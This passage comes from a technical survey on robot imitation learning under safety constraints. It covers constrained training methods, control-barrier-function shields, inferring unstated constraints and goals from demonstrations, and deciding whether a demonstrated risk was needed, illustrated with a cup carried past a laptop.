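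Other penalties can do better. One that applies only to the excess over 10% would give exactly 10% for any λ above 5.6, though the designer would still have to find a large enough λ. Training can also adjust λ automatically, raising it while the policy breaks the limit and lowering it afterward. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that this technique, *Lagrangian relaxation*, is sensitive to the starting value of λ and can make λ oscillate. They apply the technique to the distance from the demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrators obeyed every constraint. Staying close to the demonstrations then keeps the policy safe, but here it would bring back the shortcut because the demonstrations break the constraint.

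### SPACE

Projection is easy when the policy is a single number, but a neural network's behavior depends on thousands or millions of weights. The method that Yang, Rosca and colleagues propose, Safe Policy Adaptation with Constrained Exploration (SPACE), handles this with small approximate steps. Each round has three:

1. **Reward.** Change the policy to earn more reward, without moving too far from the previous policy.
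2. **Demonstrator.** If the result is more than h_D from the demonstrator, project it onto the set of policies within that distance.
3. **Constraint.** If the result exceeds the cost limit, project it onto the set of policies that meet the limit.

The constraint comes last, so it overrides the reward and the demonstrations. The program approximates the costs linearly, which is accurate only for small changes, so a step can still slightly exceed the limit.

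The second and third steps can be incompatible. In the laptop example, if distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's 60% and h_D is 0.1, the policy has to take the shortcut at least 38% of the time to stay close enough. A policy that takes it only 10% of the time is at a distance of 0.55, so the two sets do not overlap until h_D reaches 0.55.

SPACE therefore starts with a small h_D and widens it whenever the cost has risen or the reward has fallen since the previous round:

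h_D ← h_D + v (J_C − h_C)²,

where v is a positive constant. If v is 0.1 and the cost is 3 above its limit, h_D grows by 0.9. Jing and colleagues' tolerance grows by a fixed percentage every round, whereas this one grows only when training seems to need it.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks:

- collecting green apples while limiting the number of red ones
- moving in a wide circle while staying inside a smaller area
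- controlling traffic lights without keeping any light red for more than seven seconds
- steering self-driving cars through a bottleneck without holding up human drivers for more than ten seconds
- driving around a race track while braking at most five times

SPACE averaged 40% more reward than the competing methods, with a tenth as many violations, and was the only method to satisfy the constraints on every task. In the traffic-light task, it ended with less reward than some competitors, but those broke the limit.

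Only the racing task used recordings of a person, who drove poorly. SPACE stayed close to that driving at first and moved away from it later. In the traffic-light task, staying near a demonstrator that broke the constraints still helped SPACE reach the limit sooner. In the circle task, SPACE earned 2.3 times as much reward with the rule that widened h_D as with a fixed h_D.

The rule may not widen h_D enough to include the best policy, so Yang and colleagues suggest running SPACE again with the learned policy as the new demonstrator. Because SPACE limits the average cost, a policy can meet the limit and still carry the cup over the laptop in some runs.

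### Interleaved projected gradient descent

Cao and Borrelli's method is for constraints that hold at every step. Each round takes one ordinary behavior cloning step, followed by a block of safety steps:

1. For each training state, compute the action that the policy would take.
2. Find the nearest safe action.
3. Adjust the network to bring its action closer to the safe one.
4. Repeat, recomputing the safe actions each time.

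The number of safety steps grows slowly, as c log(t + 2) rounded up, where t counts the rounds from zero. With c = 2, the first round has 2 safety steps and the thousandth has 14. The designer doesn't have to balance safety against imitation with a single weight. If each safety step reliably moves the actions toward the safe set, the policy's violations on the training states shrink to zero.

The main test used a simulated racing car. A network learned to copy an expert program that drove the car. During training, the network gradually took over the driving, while the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each state. The car violated the constraint if it left the permitted part of the track or turned more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction.

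| Driver | Runs with a violation | Lap time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 |
| Expert, with unsafe actions corrected as it drove | 0% | 5.219 |
| Behavior cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 |
| Behavior cloning of the corrected expert | 6.7% | 5.189 |
| Behavior cloning with the best penalty | 5.8% | 5.136 |
| Interleaved safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 |

In the fourth row, the corrected expert never broke a limit, but the network that copied it did so in one run out of 15, so clean demonstrations alone can't be relied on. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10 increased violations from 5.8% to 20.7%. In the laptop example, a larger λ always means fewer violations, but that example assumes that training finds the best policy. In a real network, a heavy penalty can make training unstable.

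The theory does not explain the racing result. Only 6% to 7.5% of the states needed a correction, and because all states share the same weights, most of each safety block's effect fell on states that needed none. The benefit seems to have come from the data. The safety steps changed how the car drove during training, which changed the states where the expert gave advice. When Cao and Borrelli used only behavior cloning to train new networks on the data from these runs, 3.6% of the new networks' runs had a violation, compared with 30.6% for networks trained on data from ordinary training. A robot that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't benefit in this way.

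The theory fits better when most states need correcting. In a simpler control problem, the unconstrained plan broke a limit from about 70% of the training states. Interleaving cut violations to 0–1% of runs within 3,800 training steps. A penalty needed a weight of 1,000 to reach 1% in 4,000 steps. The guarantee covers only the training states, and Cao and Borrelli still recommend checking the robot's actions at run time.

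### Checking each action at run time

A *shield*, or safety filter, sits between the policy and the motors. It passes safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. Many shields use a *control barrier function*, h(x), which is positive when the robot's physical state x is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The shield requires

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a function that increases with h and is zero at the boundary. For example, let h be the cup's distance from the forbidden area, and let α(h) be 2h per second. At 20 cm, the cup may approach at up to 40 cm per second. At 5 cm, it may approach at 10 cm per second, and at the boundary it may not get any closer. A robot that starts in the safe area therefore stays there, provided that the shield's model of the robot is accurate and there is always an action that satisfies the condition.

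If the policy proposes an action a, the shield solves

minimize ‖ã − a‖² over all actions ã that satisfy the condition.

The shield projects a single action, whereas SPACE projects the whole policy. If the cup is 5 cm away and the policy proposes approaching at 30 cm per second, the shield lowers the speed to 10 cm per second and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. It needs no retraining, so a person can add a new constraint the same day.

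*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lets people define the barrier by example. Its system, SECURE, trains a network to output positive numbers for states in ordinary demonstrations and negative numbers for states that people consider nearly dangerous. A person can safely provide examples of nearly dangerous states by moving an arm close to a stationary robot.

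While the robot works, SECURE samples many actions from the policy and keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition. It uses the average of these actions if that is also safe, and otherwise uses the safe action nearest to the average. When too few samples are safe, it searches more widely.

In a simulation where a car had to avoid 16 others, the shield cut dangerous runs from 75.4% to 4.2%, and success stayed about the same. When a simulated arm had to push a tall block without toppling it, dangerous runs fell from 31.3% to zero and success rose from 52.9% to 96.6%. In a cutting task with a real robot, the knife touched a person's arm in all ten runs without the shield and in none with it.

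Twelve people also taught a robot to place a cup of coffee near them. They gave the highest ratings to a policy trained on everybody's demonstrations with a barrier trained on the individual's own examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. One person found a barrier trained on everybody's examples too cautious, while another felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face.

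SECURE assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, so if 60% of the demonstrations pass over the laptop, it would learn that the space above the laptop is safe. A stated constraint avoids this problem because a program can calculate h directly from the positions of the cup and the laptop.

Both kinds of barrier depend on predicting what an action will do. In *SHIELD*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) address this for humanoid robots by learning the errors of a physical model from real runs. The resulting safety guarantee is probabilistic.

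### When the shield leads the robot somewhere unfamiliar

A shield can keep the cup away from the laptop and still leave the robot unable to finish the task. If every demonstration goes straight over the laptop, the policy keeps outputting actions along that route, and the shield stops the cup at the edge or pushes it to one side. The robot is then in a state that no demonstration covers, and the policy's next action may be useless.

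*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) measured this with robots working near people. Without a shield, every real-world run broke a safety constraint. When the robot sorted blocks while a person reached for some of them, its success rate was 43% with a barrier-function shield and 80% with a shield that slows or stops the robot but keeps it on its intended path. In simulation, the success rate was 4% with the barrier function, 69% with the braking shield, and 70% for the same controller with no shield.

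Braking works because the person eventually moves away, but a robot that can only brake would wait in front of the laptop forever. For obstacles that stay put, the policy must be able to reach the goal another way.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested whether more varied demonstrations would supply one. In two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, they placed an obstacle on the direct path. They trained two large robot models, each on 50 ordinary demonstrations per task plus 150 of one of the kinds below. The ranges cover both tasks and both models, with 20 runs for each combination.

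| Additional demonstrations | Shield | Runs without a collision | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | No | 0% | 0% |
| Direct path | Yes | 100% | 5–40% |
| Curved and offset paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 100% | 65–75% |
| Paths around an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75–90% |

Every row used the same number of demonstrations, so their variety accounts for the improvement. This supports Datres and colleagues' argument for keeping both routes past the lamp.

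Training on varied paths did not remove the need for the shield. Without the shield, one of the models avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on paths around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Another option is to train the policy with the shield in place, as in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026). The shield corrects the policy during training, so the policy learns to avoid triggering unnecessary corrections. This requires practice, and a policy that has learned to rely on a shield may be unsafe without it.

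A shield learned from data can also be wrong. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports that a shield trained in advance reduced the share of safe runs from 57.8% to 18.2% on one task and from 45.5% to 27.3% on another. A version that kept adapting to the current policy made both tasks safer.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports a similar problem with an imitation policy that succeeded safely in 52% of runs. One learned shield lowered this to 42%. Another, which also steered away from situations where its predictions were unreliable, raised it to 57% and cut failures from 44% to 15%. But unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%, so most of the avoided failures became unfinished tasks. This trade-off is good when the robot is working next to a laptop, but poor if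 an unfinished task is itself dangerous.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a learned shield made no unnecessary corrections to a policy trained on carefully chosen demonstrations.

### When the constraints can't all hold

Projection works only if some policy or action satisfies every constraint, and sometimes none does. Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second when a pedestrian steps out 10 meters ahead. To stop in time, it has to brake at v²/2d = 100/20 = 5 meters per second squared. If another constraint limits braking to 3 meters per second squared for the passengers' comfort, the car can't both obey that limit and avoid hitting the pedestrian by braking.

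Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, argue against dropping such recordings, because they contain expert behavior in the most critical situations. The augmented Lagrangian method combines penalties with multipliers that change during training. When the constraints conflict, its standard version minimizes the combined violation. In the example, that means braking at 4, which is uncomfortable and still doesn't avoid hitting the pedestrian.

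Their version ranks the constraints. The less important one gets a penalty that shrinks relative to the other's as training continues. In the limit, the method does three things in order:

1. It satisfies the more important constraint exactly.
2. Among the policies that do so, it minimizes the violation of the less important constraint.
3. Among those that remain, it picks the policy that best imitates the demonstrations.

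The car would therefore brake at 5, exceeding the comfort limit only as much as it has to. If both constraints can hold at once, the method satisfies both.

Andrews and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose expert driver braked too gently in some emergencies. Over 2,000 drives with each policy, these were the collision rates:

| Policy | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|
| Expert | 18% |
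| Acceleration limit only | 31% |
| Both constraints, equally important | 14% |
| Both constraints, pedestrian first | 0% |

The second row shows that enforcing a constraint can make a policy more dangerous than the demonstrations. The expert sometimes braked harder than the limit allowed, but the learned policy could not brake that hard.

The proof assumes that the problem is convex, which is not generally true of neural networks, and that the more important constraint can be satisfied by itself. A shield's constraint can also be impossible to satisfy at run time, when no action passes its test. In that case, the shield in *Turning Safety into Competence* hands control to a separate fallback policy trained for safety.

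Someone also has to choose the ranking. The demonstrations may help with this, since a driver who brakes hard for a pedestrian is putting the pedestrian's safety ahead of the passengers' comfort.

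## Inferring constraints from demonstrations and judging whether a risk was needed

People often leave out limits that seem too obvious to mention. Suppose nobody says "never over the laptop", but all ten people who carry the cup to the upper shelf go around the laptop, although the route over it is shorter. The goal alone gives them no reason to take the detour, so they are probably respecting a constraint. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) describe the idea as forbidding highly rewarding behavior that the expert could have chosen but didn't.

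Inferring a constraint from demonstrations requires predicting what people would do without it. If nobody would have wanted to take a route, the fact that nobody took it is very weak evidence of a constraint.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the version of noisy rationality that applies to whole paths. If C is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a path ξ is

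P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ avoids C, and 0 otherwise.

R(ξ) is the total reward of path ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every path that avoids C. Adding a constraint makes Z(C) smaller, which raises the probability of each remaining path. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most predicted behavior without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose there are only two routes, over the laptop or around it, and people with no constraint would go over it 73% of the time. The probability that ten such people all go around is then 0.27¹⁰, or about two in a million. If the space above the laptop is forbidden, the probability that all ten go around is 1.

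There are far too many combinations of constraints to check, so the program adds them one at a time:

1. Predict how people would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each state, action or feature that no demonstration contains, calculate the share of predicted paths that include it.
3. Forbid the one with the largest share.
4. Stop when another constraint would hardly improve the match between the predicted and demonstrated paths.

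After i rounds, the chosen constraints rule out at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i constraints would rule out. This bound is 75% for two constraints and never less than 63%. Without the stopping rule, the program could go on to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

With 100 simulated demonstrations in a 9-by-9 grid, the program found several of the true constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, a move people would rarely make even if it were allowed. In a test with 16 volunteers, it first learned a reward from people crossing an empty floor, then inferred an obstacle from the paths of people walking around it. It also inferred three constraints that didn't exist.

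*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this approach beyond small worlds with known dynamics. But several sets of constraints may explain the same demonstrations, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) points out, and better computation can't remove that ambiguity.

### Using more than one task

Demonstrations of other tasks can reduce the ambiguity. If people also carry plates to the sink and books to the desk, they pass through more of the room, and fewer places look forbidden merely because nobody had a reason to go there.

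Kim and colleagues' method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy for each task to maximize reward under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalize those policies as much as possible relative to the experts. All the tasks share one constraint. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for it. With data from one task, the method inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. With data from all ten, it recovered most of the real maze. Learning a separate constraint for each task and averaging them did not work.

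That method has to know the reward for each task. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, avoid this with CoCoRL, short for "Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning". They summarize each demonstrator's policy π_i by its expected features f(π_i), and accept any policy π that satisfies

f(π) = Σ λ_i f(π_i), where the λ_i are not negative and add up to 1.

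Suppose one person holds the cup near the laptop for 2 seconds and tilts it for 10, and another holds it there for 6 seconds and tilts it for 4. CoCoRL accepts a policy with 4 seconds near the laptop and 7 seconds of tilting because it is halfway between the two demonstrations. If each limit applies to a weighted sum of these times, this policy can't exceed a limit that both people respected. CoCoRL rejects 6 seconds near the laptop with 10 seconds of tilting because the combination might exceed a limit, even though each time appears in a safe demonstration.

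In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at an intersection and then had to drive straight through. Every policy it found within its safe set was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations, they also earned high rewards. When it couldn't find a policy, it stopped before the intersection. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only mix what the experts did, so it may perform very badly on a new task. This is a real limitation, but Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set would be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

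Experts may also differ in what they want. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) infer shared constraints and individual preferences together, so that one expert's preference is not mistaken for a constraint on everyone.

### Finding the boundary without crossing it

A robot that learns constraints by trial and error may have to break them first. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) generates the violations in a learned simulation instead. The program makes small random changes to an expert's actions and predicts the resulting paths. If a path would score higher than the expert's, the program labels it forbidden, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) uses the same reasoning to label simulated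 paths as unsafe.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also trained on possibly unsafe data. In five simulated robot tasks, the new method produced 35% to 97% fewer violations than the earlier one. But the proof behind it assumes that the expert is perfectly efficient as well as safe. If the expert overlooks a quicker route, the program may classify that route as forbidden.

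Vishwakarma and colleagues learn a barrier function h from recordings of positions, with no actions or safety labels. They train a discriminator to give high scores to the expert's moves and low scores to the robot's, but restrict the score for a move from s to s′ to the form

h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)).

This condition is the step-by-step version of the one a shield enforces. Learning to recognize expert behavior therefore also produces a barrier. In 20 trials with a small robotic car and unfamiliar obstacle layouts, a planner trained this way had no collisions and reached the goal 13 times. The same planner without the barrier collided six times and never reached the goal. The method assumes that the expert's data is safe and the robot's is unsafe, so it can be too cautious when the expert demonstrates only a few of the valid routes.

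The inferred forbidden region can also be larger than the hazard. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, constraint inference recovers all the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. For a car driving toward a tree, that includes the ground where it is too late to brake or turn. In the paper's simulations, the inferred region around the same obstacle was larger for a sluggish car than for an agile one.

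A constraint learned from a clumsy demonstrator is too strict for an agile robot. One learned from an agile demonstrator can be dangerous for a clumsy robot that only checks its current state against the constraint. If a person can stop the cup within 2 cm and the robot needs 10 cm, a boundary learned from the person will stop the robot too late. A robot that plans ahead with an accurate model of its own movements can avoid this.

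### What one risky demonstration does

Suppose that nine people go around the laptop and one goes over it. Scobee and Sastry's formula assigns these demonstrations zero probability if the space above the laptop is forbidden, so the program rejects that constraint, however strongly the other nine demonstrations support it. CoCoRL adds the route over the laptop to its safe set, along with every mixture of that route and the others.

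Scobee and Sastry suggest that future work allow for occasional violations. If each person has a 5% chance of breaking the constraint, nine detours and one shortcut are almost 6,000 times as likely with the constraint as without it. But this calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten learned the shortcut from the same teacher, ten violations may reflect only one mistake.

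Other methods replace the ban with a limit on average cost, like the one in SPACE. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn from demonstrations what should count toward such a limit. Their method must be given the reward, and it assumes the experts stay within the limit on average. If one demonstration in ten went over the laptop, the robot could learn to go over it in one run out of ten.

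A third option is to give each violation a penalty, as in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022). In the laptop example, the shortcut earns 1 more than the detour before the penalty w is subtracted. People took one shortcut for every nine detours, so exp(1 − w) = 1/9 and w is about 3.2. A robot that maximizes reward minus this penalty will always take the detour. If six people in ten had taken the shortcut, w would be only about 0.6, and the robot would always take the shortcut. This approach assumes that people broke the rule because the benefit seemed worth it, so it counts a careless slip as evidence that the rule matters less.

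When outcomes depend on chance, a violation may also reflect a willingness to take risks. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, estimate the demonstrator's risk tolerance along with the constraint, which requires a model of how likely each outcome is.

Labels can avoid much of this guesswork. In *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (2018), Pham, De Magistris and colleagues learn constraints from both positive and negative examples. A positive action must satisfy every learned constraint, and a negative one must break at least one. An action counts as negative if it makes failure unavoidable, as when a driver accelerates when it is already time to brake. But by this definition, a lucky pass over the laptop still counts as positive, because a spill was still avoidable.

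### Was the risk needed?

To judge a risky demonstration, it helps to compare its route with the safest feasible route to the same goal. The extra risk was needless if

(p − p₀) H > c₀ − c,

where p and p₀ are the probabilities of harm on the route taken and the safest route, H is the size of the harm, and c and c₀ are the costs of the two routes. The left side is the expected harm that the safer route would have avoided, and the right side is what it would have cost to avoid it.

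Suppose the route over the laptop takes 6 seconds and has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. A clear detour takes 10 seconds and has a 0.01% chance of causing the same damage. If a second is worth one cent, the shortcut saved 4 cents' worth of time and added $9.90 of expected damage. The risk was therefore unnecessary, even though nothing was spilled.

Now suppose boxes block the detour. The person could still carry the cup higher and more slowly over the laptop, which takes 10 seconds and reduces the chance of damage to 0.4%. If that is the safest feasible route, taking it involves no needless risk, but rushing across in 6 seconds still adds $6 of expected harm to save 4 cents' worth of time.

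A risk can be needed for the goal without being worth taking. Even the careful route has an expected harm of $4, which is too much if putting the cup away is worth only $1, but may be reasonable if the cup contains medicine that somebody needs immediately. The comparison should also include less obvious alternatives, such as moving the laptop first. If that takes the person 20 seconds, nearly all the risk can be removed for 20 cents, and even the careful trip over the laptop was needless.

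If a person takes the shortcut when the detour is clear, that is evidence that they either don't mind the risk or weren't paying attention. If the shortcut is the only way to reach the shelf, even a person who strongly dislikes the risk may take it, so the robot can infer little about what they would do if the detour were clear. The robot therefore needs to know which routes were open during the demonstration. It should also use its own probability of spilling the cup, since a route that is safe enough for a steady-handed person may not be safe enough for the robot.

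### Scoring demonstrations against written rules

If someone has written the rules down, a program can measure how well each demonstration follows them. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, do this with a formal language for rules about how measurements change over time. Its operators include G, for "always", and F, for "at some point". The rule "always keep the cup at least 10 cm from the laptop" becomes

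G(d(t) − 10 > 0),

where d(t) is the horizontal distance in centimeters at time t. The score, or *robustness*, is the smallest value of d(t) − 10 along the path. A detour that comes within 18 cm of the laptop scores +8, and a path directly over it scores −10. A path that comes within 7 cm scores −3, so the program can distinguish a small violation from a large one. For F, the score is the largest value instead of the smallest.

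Puranic and colleagues separate hard rules, such as safety limits, from soft ones, such as efficiency. Each rule's weight starts as the total number of rules minus the number that take priority over it. With one hard rule and one soft rule, the weights start at 2 and 1, and softmax rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. A demonstration's total is the weighted sum of its scores on each rule.

Suppose the distance scores are divided by 10, and the soft rule rewards speed. The detour scores 0.8 for distance and 0.1 for speed, so its weighted total is 0.61. The shortcut scores −1 and 0.5, which gives −0.60. If a demonstration breaks a hard rule, the program assigns the demonstration's total only to the states where the violation happened. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the space above the laptop without learning to avoid the earlier grasp.

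However, the sum can rank a path that breaks a hard rule above one that keeps it. A path that breaks the distance rule by 0.5 cm but scores 0.9 for speed totals 0.21, while one that keeps the rule with 1 cm to spare but scores 0.1 for speed totals only 0.10. Ranking demonstrations by the hard rules first would prevent this. Puranic and colleagues limit the danger by ending any training run that breaks a hard rule. In their experiments, the method outperformed a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

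### When experts keep breaking the rule

Suppose the written rule is "never over the laptop", and experts record 50 demonstrations. They take a detour in all 40 where it is clear. In the other ten, boxes block the detour, and they carry the cup over the laptop, moving slowly and holding it high. If experts broke the rule by accident 5% of the time, the chance of ten violations in those ten cases would be about one in ten trillion, so they are clearly treating the rule as if it had an exception.

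That doesn't mean the person who wrote the rule would agree. The experts may share a bad habit or rely on skill that the robot doesn't have. The lack of accidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if each trip had a one-in-four chance of a spill, ten trips in a row would all be spill-free about 6% of the time. If the experts deleted recordings that ended in a spill, the remaining ones would be even weaker evidence about the risk.

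The robot can use the pattern to work out exactly what to ask: "May I go over the laptop when the detour is blocked, if I move slowly?" The case for an exception is stronger if independent experts break the rule only in the same specific circumstances, take extra care when they do, and have no safer way to reach the goal. But somebody may have written the rule precisely because experts kept taking this risk, so the robot should keep enforcing it until that person approves the exception.

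## Deciding whether the demonstrator failed or the goal was misstated

People who keep missing a stated goal may be aiming at something else, just as experts who keep breaking a rule in the same circumstances may have found an exception to it. The robot with the cup has the goal "upper shelf", but four recent recordings end with the cup on the lower one. Either the people who made them failed, or the goal is wrong, perhaps because the upper shelf is loose. A success check would discard the recordings either way.

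### Working out the odds

Suppose 2% of stated goals are wrong. A person who wants the cup on the upper shelf leaves it on the lower one 5% of the time, and a person who wants it on the lower shelf puts it there 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, after n demonstrations that end on the lower shelf,

odds that the goal is misstated = (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.80 / 0.05)ⁿ.

The odds that the goal is misstated rise 16-fold with each demonstration that misses it. The probability is about 25% after one miss, so the stated goal is still probably right, but it rises to about 84% after two and 99% after three.

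The result depends heavily on how often demonstrators make mistakes. If novices miss the upper shelf 40% of the time, each demonstration only doubles the odds that the goal was misstated, and three demonstrations raise the probability to just 14%.

With the original rates, each cup that ends on the upper shelf multiplies the odds that the goal was misstated by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. All eight demonstrations together, five low and three high, give a 99.5% probability that it was misstated. That figure assumes the stated goal was either right for all eight or wrong for all eight. Taken separately, the first four demonstrations give 0.3% and the last four more than 99.9%, which would make sense if the shelf came loose between the two sessions.

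### One cause behind every failure

The formula also assumes that people slip independently. A jammed gripper that can't carry a cup above the lower shelf would produce the same four recordings, regardless of what anyone wanted. Suppose such a jam has a 1% chance of occurring, so the three explanations have prior probabilities of 2%, 1% and 97%.

| Lower-shelf demonstrations in a row | Goal misstated | Gripper jammed | Separate slips |
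|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 13% | 65% |
| 2 | 51% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 82% | 0% |

The probability that the goal was misstated now peaks at about half, then falls as more identical recordings are added. This is because even people who want the lower shelf sometimes miss it, while a jammed gripper produces the same result every time.

A different kind of evidence is much more informative than more evidence of the same kind. If a fourth person uses a different gripper and still chooses the lower shelf, the probability that the goal was misstated rises from 50% to 94%.

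The way an attempt fails can also help show whether the demonstrator failed or the goal was misstated. Suppose, under the two original explanations, that people who miss the upper shelf visibly reach for it first 60% of the time, while people who want the lower shelf do so 2% of the time. One lower-shelf demonstration that includes such a reach lowers the probability of a misstated goal to about 1%, below where it started. A robot that checks only the final state would raise it to 25%.

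### How people read a failed attempt

Small children seem to use clues of this sort. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, had 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail to perform certain acts, while comparison groups saw the complete act or a control. The children who saw only failures could still work out the intended act and perform it. In a second experiment, a mechanical device traced the same movements and the children did not produce the acts, so the movements alone were apparently not enough.

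In a related experiment, infants watched an adult succeed with an odd method, turning on a lamp by touching it with the forehead. Gergely, Bekkering and Király found in *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* that infants copied the head touch more often when the adult's hands had been free than when they had been occupied. Occupied hands explain the odd method, whereas an adult with free hands presumably had some reason to use the head. Gergely and colleagues concluded that infants judge whether an action is rational given the constraints of the situation.

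Later researchers have disputed this. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* replicated the effect: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the hands were free, and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when infants could first get used to the occupied hands, 11 of 15 copied the head touch. That study suggests occupied hands simply distract infants from what the head is doing. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference in copying between covered hands (10 of 20 infants) and visible ones (4 of 10), though a real effect could easily go undetected in groups that small.

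Paulus and colleagues proposed in 2011 that imitation depends on whether the infant's posture resembles the adult's and whether the action has a visible effect. Buttelmann and Zmyj replied in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (2012) that the results behind this proposal have other explanations.

The dispute is about infants, and a robot can use the reasoning whichever side is right. As with the detour around the laptop, choosing the lower shelf is stronger evidence of what the demonstrator wanted if they could have chosen the higher one.

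### Showing and doing

People also act differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) placed three possible goals on a grid and asked 60 people to move to a given one. Half earned a bonus for reaching it, and the other half earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. The second group more often chose paths that ruled out the other goals, on average 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

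Their model of a teacher is

P(path | goal) ∝ P(learner infers the goal | path)^α,

where a larger α means a more careful teacher. Suppose an observer would be 90% sure of the upper shelf if the cup rises before it moves sideways, but only 60% sure if it moves sideways first. A teacher with α = 1 lifts first 60% of the time, and one with α = 5 does so 88% of the time.

In a second experiment, some colored tiles deducted points and others were safe. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were demonstrating it wandered across several kinds of safe tile, and some looped back and forth where two safe colors met. A standard inverse reinforcement learning program learned the values of the tiles better from these demonstrations than from the efficient routes, although it had no model of teaching.

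A detour in a demonstration may be deliberate emphasis, and a robot should consider that before counting it as a slip. Teachers may also take more care over where they finish, or delete a recording that went wrong. If that cuts the rate of accidental lower-shelf endings from 5% to 1%, a single demonstration that ends at the lower shelf raises the probability of a misstated goal to 62%.

### Failures of planning

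Noisy rationality treats a failure as a series of unlucky choices, but many failures come from a single short-sighted plan. For example, a person might fill the upper shelf with plates, find no room left for the cup, and put it on the lower shelf, where nobody wanted it.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people as planners with limited patience:

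1. The person draws a search budget, which is the number of situations they will consider before acting.
2. They search for a route to goal g, usually looking at promising situations first. The probability of considering situation s next is proportional to exp(−f(s, g)/γ), where f is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining distance, and γ sets how erratic the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, they carry out whatever partial plan they have.
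4. They plan again when that plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The observing program keeps many guesses about the person's goal and plan, and gives more weight to those that predict what the person does next. In one test, an agent in a maze used its first key on a door near a blue gem without noticing that it needed two other keys to reach the gem. The agent could no longer reach it, but the program correctly inferred that the gem had been the agent's goal.

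Eight people judged the agent's goal along ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. The program's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a method based on noisy rationality. On a path where the agent turned back for a second key, the noisy-rationality method kept favoring the wrong gem, because under its assumptions people are fairly likely to undo their own actions at random.

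The program also did reasonably well on paths from five real people. Three quarters of the way through a path, it ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a task of spelling words with blocks. But it chose from lists of three and five goals, and if the true goal is missing from the list, the program can't find it even with a better model of planning.

### Options the person never had

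A person may also fail to choose the best option because it was not among the options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

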